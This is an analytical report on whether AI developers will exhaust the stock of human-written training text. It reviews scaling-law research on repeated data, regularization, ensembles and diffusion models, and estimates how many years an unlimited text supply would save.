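A model is overtrained if it has more training tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. Companies overtrain models to make them cheaper to run, and accept slightly worse performance in return. Villalobos and colleagues measure overtraining in multiples of the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so a model overtrained by 5 times has 100 tokens per parameter. Compared with a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute, it needs √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens and has 2.2 times fewer parameters.

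| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Tokens needed at the same compute | Projected full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1× | 2028 |
| 5 times | 100 | 2.2× | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 10× | 2025 |

To estimate how far a company might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled one that divides its compute between training a model and running it for customers. Demand is higher when the model's excess loss or its price is lower. The more strongly customers respond to quality and price, the more the company gains by overtraining. Depending on the assumptions, the most profitable choice is close to 20 tokens per parameter, 5 times that, or even 100 times that. At 5 times, a training run would use the whole stock of text with about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, about an eighth of the compute that a compute-optimal run would need to do so.

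Real models vary as much as the theoretical ones. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, so it was overtrained by about 11 times. The 8-billion-parameter version was overtrained by close to 100 times. Developers usually overtrain their largest models less because overtraining at that scale is expensive. The projection for 2025 required overtraining the largest models by 100 times, and no training set known to be that large appeared in time.

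### Why the 2022 forecast was wrong

An earlier version of this forecast has already failed. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that language models would exhaust high-quality text in 2024. The median date was early 2024 when projected from compute and mid-2024 when projected from the trend in datasets. Low-quality text would last until sometime between 2032 and 2040.

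An earlier estimate put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Two findings in 2023 raised that estimate. The RefinedWeb paper showed that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections do, which increased the estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that a model can be trained on the same data several times with little loss of benefit, which increased it by another factor of 2 to 5.

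Together the two findings multiply the stock by 10 to 25. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, that should postpone full use by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for nearly all of the move from 2024 to 2028. The increase came from researchers learning to get more from existing text, not from any new text. They could do so again, although the present estimate already includes the gain from training on the same text more than once.

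The forecasters' dates assumed no major advances in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic. They named better ways of extracting good text from poor sources as one likely advance. When they polled members of their own team, the average answer was only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### The position in late 2026

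The disclosed training sets are well below the estimated stock. Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, has 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 and 23 trillion for GLM 4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. From Llama 3 in April 2024 to Qwen3 a year later, the largest training set on the list grew by a factor of 2.4, in line with the trend. The list also has 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This is weak evidence that anyone has trained on that much text, because the list mixes disclosed and estimated sizes and the figure is far higher than those for comparable models.

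More is known about compute. According to Our World in Data, which publishes Epoch AI's figures, the largest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that a cluster of 400,000 chips is planned next. There may be larger undisclosed runs, since about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure. The estimates are also imprecise. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives error margins from a factor of 3, where a developer has published technical details, to a factor of 31, where Epoch AI is making its best guess.

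If OpenAI had spent all of GPT-6 Astra's compute on predicting text, at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 56 trillion tokens. With overtraining by 5 times, it would have needed 125 trillion, which is more than the roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text but far less than the 300 trillion available when models train on the same text more than once. The true number is probably lower in both cases, because the compute estimate covers every stage of training, including any reinforcement learning OpenAI did after the text-prediction stage.

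Compute-optimal training would use the full stock of text at 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which is still 53 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, the largest training run will reach that level in the first half of 2029, slightly later than the 2024 median. If models are overtrained by a factor of 5, the text would run out around the end of 2027.

Compute may not grow that steadily. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI attributed partly to pressure to release a product quickly. Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI calculated that the data centre campuses under discussion at the time of its study could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3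 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. A compute-optimal run needs about 180 trillion tokens at the bottom of this range, which the estimated stock would cover, and 1,000 trillion at the top. So it is quite possible that developers will run short of power before they run short of text, in which case an unlimited supply of data would help them little before 2030.

No newer count of the world's text has replaced the 2024 one, but a recent collection provides a rough check on the allowance for quality. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes an open multilingual dataset of about 50 terabytes, extracted from about 7.2 petabytes of web archives that include 57 full Common Crawl snapshots. Villalobos and colleagues note that a web page, with its code and other material, is 10 to 20 times larger than its plain text. The archives might therefore hold 360 to 720 terabytes of text, and the dataset would be 7% to 14% of that,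 near the bottom of their 10% to 40% range. The comparison cannot narrow the range by much, because the archives contain many copies of the same pages and file sizes depend on compression.

### The shortage of Chinese text

The worldwide total is split very unevenly between languages. According to figures from the web-tracking service W3Techs, cited in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese. If Chinese also made up 1.3% of the 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text, that would be about 1.3 trillion tokens, slightly less than DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

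But such shares are hard to measure. Villalobos and colleagues compared sources whose estimates of English's share of the web ranged from 20% to 59%, and they warned that their own methods might miss text from outside the West. The Chinese share could easily be several times larger than 1.3%.

Much Chinese writing is also out of reach. Stan reports that WeChat, China's main messaging app, and the video platform Douyin do not share their data with outside developers, and that publishers have begun to ban AI training on their work. The platforms' owners may be able to train on their own data, but other Chinese companies have to use poorer sources.

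Chinese developers do not depend on Chinese text alone. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, many times more than the 1.3% share would provide, so if that share is even roughly right, most of its training data must have come from elsewhere. A model can learn programming or physics from English text, but English text is less likely to cover Chinese case law or how a hospital in Chengdu keeps its records, so the shortage is mainly of text on local subjects like these. The Chinese government's response fits this reading. In June 2026 its National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for particular fields, including manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance and agriculture.

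## What more compute can get from a fixed dataset

A developer that runs out of new text can train on the old text again, build a bigger model or change its training methods. These options use more compute instead of more data, and the better they work, the less an unlimited supply of new text would help. The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens already allows for training on the same text more than once.

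### The value of repeated text

The evidence for counting repeats comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, first released in 2023. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each. The model that made four passes through 44 billion different tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the model that made a single pass through 178 billion different tokens.

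To describe such results, they replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with effective data, D′, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The values then form a geometric series, whose sum is approximately

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. While R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. As R grows, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and D′ levels off at U(1 + R\*), so under this formula no number of passes can do better than a single pass through 16.4 times as much new text.

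Suppose a developer has 1 trillion unique tokens. Four passes give

D′ = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7 trillion

and 40 passes give

D′ = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−39/15.4)) ≈ 15.2 trillion

The first three repeats are therefore worth 2.7 trillion new tokens, almost as many as they contain. The next 36 are worth 11.5 trillion, less than a third of the tokens they contain, and all further repeats together could add at most 1.2 trillion.

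The formula cannot produce a rising loss, although some models in the study got worse with more passes or more parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of those runs out of the fit, arguing that a developer can stop training before the loss rises. They also expected better regularization to prevent the harm from excess parameters.

### When more passes do harm

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, filled this gap with an explicit penalty for overfitting:

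L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·(N/U)

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with every repeated token counted as if it were new. The fourth term grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, because a large model can memorise a small dataset more easily. P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 under ordinary training settings.

With their constants, a model with 500 million parameters and 500 million unique tokens has these penalties:

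| Passes | Data penalty | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.023 | 0.730 |
| 4 | 0.526 | 0.069 | 0.595 |
| 8 | 0.391 | 0.161 | 0.552 |
| 16 | 0.291 | 0.346 | 0.636 |

The sum is lowest after seven or eight passes. After 16 passes the model is worse than it was after four, although it has used four times as much compute.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 passes. The runs with repeated text used at most 800 million unique tokens. On those runs, the law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants, in which each repeat does more damage than the last, explained 99%.

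They then calculated the best model size and number of passes under each law for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and trained the three resulting models.

| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, with repeats counted as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty (four constants) | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

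Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The three losses are about 3.02, 2.96 and 2.88, a large spread for models trained with the same amount of compute. The third model also did best across 19 language tasks, but the second did slightly worse than the first despite its lower perplexity.

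The result contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to use smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the earlier study's use of the Chinchilla constants, which came from DeepMind's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in the earlier study's own single-pass runs, while refitted constants explained 99%. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also predicts that larger models and fewer passes work better.

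Separate experiments support the simple form of the penalty. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs on repeated text with runs of the same model on an equal number of new tokens. The extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to R·N/U. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

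Four passes did so little harm in the 2023 study because N/U was small. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter over four passes has five unique tokens per parameter, so N/U is 0.2. The overfitting penalty is then about 0.023 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.014, close to the 0.5% difference that Muennighoff and colleagues measured.

When data is limited, the ratio of parameters to unique tokens (N/U) rises as models grow. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens and found that the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number for web text stayed near four. Larger models therefore need fewer passes only when they have no more unique text than smaller ones.

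The benefit of repeating data also depends on the kind of text and the order of the repeats. In the runs where the amount of text grew with the model, training for 12 passes instead of one still lowered the loss for web text but raised it for program code. Going through the whole dataset repeatedly worked far better than repeating each part several times before moving to the next.

### Stronger weight decay

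The constant P depends on how a developer trains. Weight decay is a form of regularization that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the training data keep reinforcing it. The data often reinforce a pattern that helps with many sentences, but rarely a detail of a single sentence. At the peak learning rate that Lovelace and colleagues used, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.002% of a parameter's value per step, and their strong setting of 1.0 removes 0.02%.

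The strong setting cut P by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, but it raised the loss of models that saw each token only once. With 250 million unique tokens, it became the better choice at around 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under the usual setting, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations made perplexity slightly worse, raising it from 22.91 to 23.13. Under the strong setting, the same increase lowered it from 21.66 to 20.34. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* also found that more repetition calls for stronger weight decay. The best value was as high as 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters.

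Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute. They first trained models on 200 million tokens of web text with a standard recipe, choosing the best number of passes over the data for each model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so more compute would not have helped with this recipe.

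They then retuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. Loss now fell steadily as models grew, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. If the trend continues, one ever larger model approaches a loss of 3.43.

### Ensembles

Kim and colleagues reached a lower limit by training many models separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training text. That is enough for each to learn somewhat different patterns and make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of the mistakes. An ensemble of just three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

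Training each ensemble member for more passes over the data, with less weight decay, made it overfit more and perform worse on its own but improved the members' averaged predictions. This lowered the estimated limit on loss for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models from 3.34 to 3.27. Increasing both the size and the number of members gave the lowest limit.

| Training recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Unique text the standard recipe would need to match it |
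|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.75 | 1× |
| One ever larger model, retuned | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters, retuned | 3.27 | not reported |
| Ever more and ever larger models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) offers an explanation for why the two methods combine well. Separately trained models share some of their error, and the rest varies from model to model. Adding models to the ensemble reduces only the part that varies, while widening the models changes both parts.

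The standard recipe in the table already uses repeated passes, so the multiplier of 5.17 is a gain beyond ordinary repetition. Kim and colleagues reached it by extrapolating twice, first to infinitely many ensemble members at each of four model sizes, then from those limits to infinite model size. Most of the estimated gain still appeared in models they actually trained. Their best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was worth 3.75 times as much text, and their best single model was worth 2.09 times as much.

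An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can avoid most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. *q0* (2026) instead reduces the compute needed for training, by building ensembles from snapshots taken during a training run. Synthetic text can add to the benefit of ensembles. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), training on reworded documents lowered the limit for ensembles by at least a further 0.12.

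The gains carried over to simple benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average. Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold reduction in the data needed when they gave an existing 3-billion-parameter model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. But the 17.5-fold figure combines the effects of several changes. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use them.

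### Diffusion models and masked text

For a time, masked diffusion models seemed to offer a way around the data shortage. During training, a random share of the tokens in a passage is hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides instead of only the words before. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model new predictions to make. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that these models kept improving over many passes, while standard models quickly began to overfit.

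Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with strong weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Model type | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model was clearly ahead. Strong weight decay helped both models, but it helped the standard model so much more that the diffusion model's advantage disappeared. The remaining difference does not prove that the diffusion model is worse, because the method gives only an upper bound on its loss. Xu and colleagues also found comparable losses at two other model sizes. The original comparison was accurate for the settings it used, but much of the difference it found came from weak regularization of the standard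 models.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had already attributed the advantage mainly to the hidden tokens, and found that standard models could match diffusion models with suitable regularization. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines which diffusion-style changes to the training text reduce overfitting in a standard model.

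Xu and colleagues tested one such combination. They trained models to predict the next token in two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. The larger model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also rose from 45% to 55%, which is only five points above the 50% expected from guessing.

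To express the gain in terms of data, Xu and colleagues needed a law for the lowest loss that a model of a given size can reach on U unique tokens after tuning. The Chinchilla formula, which treats the benefit of data as independent of model size, doesn't work well for this. In their experiments, cutting the dataset from 400 million to 100 million tokens hurt larger models more. Their SoftQ law lets the two shortages interact:

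L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

A small model cannot absorb much extra text, and adding parameters to a large model helps little if it has too little text. The constant ρ sets how sharply the main limit shifts between model size and the amount of text. The formula has the same form as the one Videau and colleagues proposed for single-pass training, with the exponents tied together. When fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula.

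By this law, adding the masked passages has about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique text. This gain is modest, since each training step now processes every passage twice.

### Does loss rise beyond some model size?

Two of these results appear to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that loss keeps falling as models grow, but the law that Bryant and Liu proposed makes it rise beyond a certain size, even with unlimited compute. They write the loss as

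L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and D counts all training tokens, including repeats. The three terms of h stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. Unlimited compute removes the second term. A larger model then reduces the first term but increases the third, and their sum is lowest at

N\* = (αaU^δ/(γc))^(1/(α+γ))

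Under this scaling law, for a fixed dataset, any model larger than N\* does worse than a model of size N\*. More unique text raises N\*, so an unlimited supply of data would also remove the limit on useful model size.

Differences in the training recipe explain the conflict. Bryant and Liu state that each fit of their law holds only for a fixed recipe, including the regularization. Kim and colleagues changed the recipe with model size, raising weight decay from 0.8 for their smallest model to 3.2 for their largest. With their standard recipe, they saw loss rise with size too. Each fixed recipe can have its own best model size, but a developer who keeps switching to a better recipe as models grow can keep lowering the loss.

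Kim and colleagues' curve rests on four model sizes, and nobody has shown that ever stronger weight decay will keep working at extreme sizes. But Muennighoff and colleagues were right to suspect that part of the harm came from poor regularization. Forecasters who treat the upturn as a fixed property of the data would underestimate what a developer with limited data can do.

Bryant and Liu also use their law to weigh the price of data against the price of compute. With free data, the best plan for their example budget is a single pass, which gives a loss of 2.14. At a price typical of web text, the best plan is 2.7 passes over about a third as much text, and the loss is again 2.14. At the price of expert-written data, it is about 1,250 passes, and the loss rises to 2.66. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the exact numbers mean little, but the example shows that repetition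 can make up for moderately expensive data much more easily than for very expensive data.

### From billions of tokens to trillions

The evidence for repeating data a few times comes from fairly large experiments. Muennighoff et al. tested four passes over 44 billion unique tokens and cite the StarCoder 2 code models as a later success with repetition at the scale of trillions of tokens. The larger gains come from much smaller experiments. When training from scratch on repeated data, Lovelace et al., Kim et al. and Xu et al. used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, over 20,000 times as many.

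Kim and colleagues expect their multiplier to persist at larger scales. The estimated limits for their recipes fell at almost the same rate between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, although the curve for each recipe was fitted to only four points. If the curves have the same exponent and irreducible loss, the multiplier is the same at every scale.

SoftQ gives a very different extrapolation, even though both teams used web text from the same collection. Its irreducible loss is 0.31, against 1.89 to 1.96 in the curves fitted by Kim and colleagues. With 10 trillion unique tokens and an infinitely large model, SoftQ predicts a loss of about 1.0, roughly half the lowest loss the other curves predict for any amount of text. Differences in set-up are unlikely to explain so large a gap. SoftQ's predictions are accurate within the range of the experiments, but at least one of these extrapolations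 must be badly wrong.

The gains also require very large models. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, whereas a compute-optimal model trained on new text has about one parameter for every 20 tokens. At Kim and colleagues' ratio, 100 trillion tokens of distinct good text would require a model with 700 trillion parameters. Training it on eight passes through that text would take about 3 × 10³⁰ operations, more than 3,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A developer could use a smaller model, but would probably get less of the gain.

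Even with enough chips, repeated training may take too long. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, studied batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. Smaller batches require more updates, which must run one after another, but they also make each update noisier, which acts as regularization. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 raised the best number of passes from 8 to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98. Other changes, including rearranging the documents into new sequences for every pass, raised the best number of passes to 32 and lowered the loss to 2.95.

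The drawback is that each update has to wait for the one before it. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and found it would need about 214 passes over the data. That is about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But with the best batch size, training would take 340 million sequential updates, or 22.6 years on about 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

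Min presents this as an illustration, because it goes thousands of times beyond the largest dataset in the experiments. More chips could shorten each update, but only up to a point, and larger batches would need fewer updates but give a higher loss. Single-pass training on new text works well with larger batches, so a developer with an unlimited supply could use many chips at once more effectively. New data could therefore save time even where repeated data would eventually give the same loss.

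## How many years an unlimited supply would save

The scaling law and the estimate of the text stock are enough for a rough answer in years. The calculation below is an original one, not a published result. It compares two developers whose training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimates for leading language models. One of them never runs out of new text. The other has 300 trillion usable tokens, the central estimate of Villalobos and colleagues, and can only build bigger models once it has used them all. Both follow the Chinchilla formula with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted:

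L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The time saved is the gap between the dates on which the two developers reach the same loss.

### No time saved before about 2029

With 300 trillion tokens, the data penalty is

B/D^β = 2085.43/(3 × 10¹⁴)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0106

In the compute-optimal split, the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, or about 0.0111. A model with that size penalty has 21.6 trillion parameters, so the training run takes

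C = 6 × 2.16 × 10¹³ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁸ operations

Villalobos and colleagues' own figure of 5 × 10²⁸ is a little higher because they assumed about 400 trillion tokens and 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gives about 14 tokens per parameter at this scale.

Below 3.9 × 10²⁸ operations, the two developers train identical models, so the unlimited supply saves no time. That limit is about 41 times the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows fivefold a year from September 2026, the largest training run will reach the limit in 2.3 years, around the start of 2029. If general AI arrives before then, an unlimited supply of text of the same quality will not have made it arrive sooner.

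A company that overtrains its models would run short earlier, but it could respond by going back to fewer tokens per parameter.

### What bigger models can still achieve

At the limit, both developers have an excess loss of about 0.0217. The developer with fixed data can then reduce only the size penalty. Even an infinitely large model would leave the data penalty of 0.0106, so bigger models can remove at most about half of this excess loss.

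The developer with unlimited data stays on the compute-optimal curve, where excess loss falls as C^(−0.178). It reaches 0.0106 when its compute has grown by a factor of

(0.0217/0.0106)^(1/0.178) ≈ 56

At fivefold growth per year, a 56-fold increase takes ln 56/ln 5 ≈ 2.5 years. After that, the developer with unlimited data has a lower loss than the other developer can ever reach.

The factor of 56 does not depend on how much text exists. The ratio of the two excess losses is 1 + β/α for any stock, so the factor is

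(1 + β/α)^((α+β)/(αβ))

A larger stock moves the whole comparison to a later date without changing its length.

### The delay for a given loss

Suppose general AI requires an excess loss of 0.0144, which the unlimited path reaches with ten times the compute at the limit. The developer with fixed data has to get there with a size penalty of 0.0144 − 0.0106 = 0.0038, which is 2.9 times smaller than at the limit. Its model must therefore be 2.9^(1/0.3478) ≈ 22 times larger, which takes 22 times the compute because the number of tokens stays the same. Compute takes 1.9 years to grow 22-fold and 1.4 years to grow tenfold, so the delay is about half a year.

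| Compute with unlimited data (limit = 1) | Excess loss reached | Compute with fixed data for the same loss | Years after the limit, unlimited data | Years after the limit, fixed data | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0163 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 0.0144 | 22 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 years |
| 30 | 0.0118 | 530 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 years |
| 40 | 0.0112 | 3,300 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 years |
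| 56 | 0.0106 | infinite | 2.5 | never | unbounded |

The delay is short at first and then grows very quickly. Models would reach the loss in the 30-fold row in early 2031 with unlimited data and near the end of 2032 with fixed data. Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to general AI.

The lower rows also require a lot of compute. The 56-fold row needs a run of 2.2 × 10³⁰ operations, while Epoch AI's study of electricity supply put the largest feasible run in 2030 at 3 × 10²⁹. That 2030 run would be about eight times the data limit, and with fixed data it would be only about 0.2 years behind a run with unlimited data.

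In a toy model of the same situation, Villalobos and colleagues fixed the dataset at 300 trillion tokens and let the AI model grow, using the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues. The gains levelled off at a loss equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling. With those constants, the expression above gives a factor of 51, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, and the corrected constants give 1.75, both of which round to two. This agreement checks only the arithmetic, because both calculations use the Chinchilla formula.

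### When the new tokens are worth less than human text

So far, the new text has been as good as human text. If D tokens from a new source are instead worth qD tokens of good human text, where q is the relative token value, the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

Write D′ = qD for the equivalent amount of human text. The compute is C = 6ND, so

6ND′ = qC

The developer's best choice of N and D′ is therefore the same as it would be with human text and a compute budget of qC, and so is the loss it reaches. At q = 0.1, its best model has about a third as many parameters as a model trained on human text with the same compute, and it trains on 3.3 times as many tokens.

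With fivefold annual growth, the time lost is ln(1/q)/ln 5 years, which is 0.4 years for q = 0.5, one year for q = 0.2 and 1.4 years for q = 0.1. A source with q = 2 would instead save 0.4 years immediately, even before human text runs out.

No developer would discard its human text, however. Suppose it keeps the 300 trillion human tokens and adds X new ones. Its equivalent amount of human text is then 300 trillion + qX, while it pays to process 300 trillion + X. Finding the best model size and the best X numerically gives these delays, all measured against an unlimited supply of good human text:

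| Training data | Delay 2 years after the limit | Delay 5 years after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 0.5 years | 2.7 years |
| New source only, q = 0.1 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Best mixture, q = 0.1 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |
| New source only, q = 0.5 | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| Best mixture, q = 0.5 | 0.3 years | 0.4 years |

Two years after the limit, the best mixture at q = 0.1 contains no new tokens, because a bigger model is a better use of the compute. Adding the new source helps only once compute has grown about 170-fold, 3.2 years after the limit. With the new source, the delay never exceeds 1.4 years, whereas with human text alone it keeps growing.

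So even a poor source would prevent a permanent plateau, as long as q stays constant however many tokens the developer uses. If the source starts to repeat itself, q falls, and if the source's total value is finite, loss still plateaus, though at a lower level. The calculation also assumes that the values of the two kinds of text add up. A new source that covers skills missing from human text could be worth more mixed with human text than on its own.

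### The effect of better data efficiency

A developer can also get more out of the text it has. Kim and colleagues estimated that using ever more and ever larger models would improve data efficiency roughly fivefold. With that gain, the whole stock of 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to 1,500 trillion.

Along the compute-optimal curve, compute grows as D^((α+β)/α), or D^2.05. Five times as much data therefore raises the limit by a factor of 5^2.05 ≈ 27, to about 1.1 × 10³⁰ operations. Compute growing fivefold a year reaches that limit two years later, in early 2031. The loss in the 30-fold row of the first table lies just past the new limit, so models would reach it with almost no delay.

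This assumes that the fivefold figure holds at this scale and that getting the extra value takes no more compute than training on the same amount of new text. Kim and colleagues' method takes much more compute, so the real gain would be smaller.

A single gain in data efficiency would delay the shortage only once. Postponing it indefinitely would require data efficiency to keep pace with the demand for text, which grows 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that better algorithms and training techniques reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 6.3. Only part of that reduction comes from better use of data, and they did not know how much. They thought such improvements might make up for the exhaustion of the stock of text.

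### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows the time from the limit until the unlimited path falls below the lowest loss possible with fixed data.

| Assumption | Compute at the limit | Date of the limit | Time saved at 30 times the limit | Years until fixed data can no longer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | start of 2029 | 1.8 years | 2.5 |
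| Stock of 100 trillion tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2027 | 1.8 years | 2.5 |
| Stock of 1,000 trillion tokens | 4.6 × 10²⁹ | 2030 | 1.8 years | 2.5 |
| Compute grows 4-fold a year | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | mid-2029 | 2.1 years | 2.9 |
| Compute grows 6-fold a year | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | late 2028 | 1.6 years | 2.2 |
| Original Chinchilla constants | 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2.0 years | 2.4 |

The 90% interval for the stock moves the limit by about three years. Slower growth in compute postpones the limit but makes each delay longer, since the developer with fixed data needs more time to build the bigger model. If compute doubled each year, the limit would arrive in 2032 and the delay would grow from 2.5 years to 5.8. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If they made compute 2.5 times more productive each year on top of fivefold growth, the delay would shrink from 2.5 years to 1.6.

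The stock of 100 trillion tokens is at the edge of the interval, but it deserves more attention than that suggests because it is roughly the amount of distinct good text. The rest is repeats, which the calculation counts as new text, and this becomes doubtful as models grow. With Lovelace and colleagues' ordinary training settings, their overfitting penalty would be about 0.010 for a model with 21.6 trillion parameters making three passes through 100 trillion tokens. That is almost as large as the size penalty or the data penalty, and it would rise in proportion to the model's size. If their law held at this scale, much bigger models would do best with a single pass, and the shortage would begin in 2027. Stronger weight decay would reduce the overfitting penalty.

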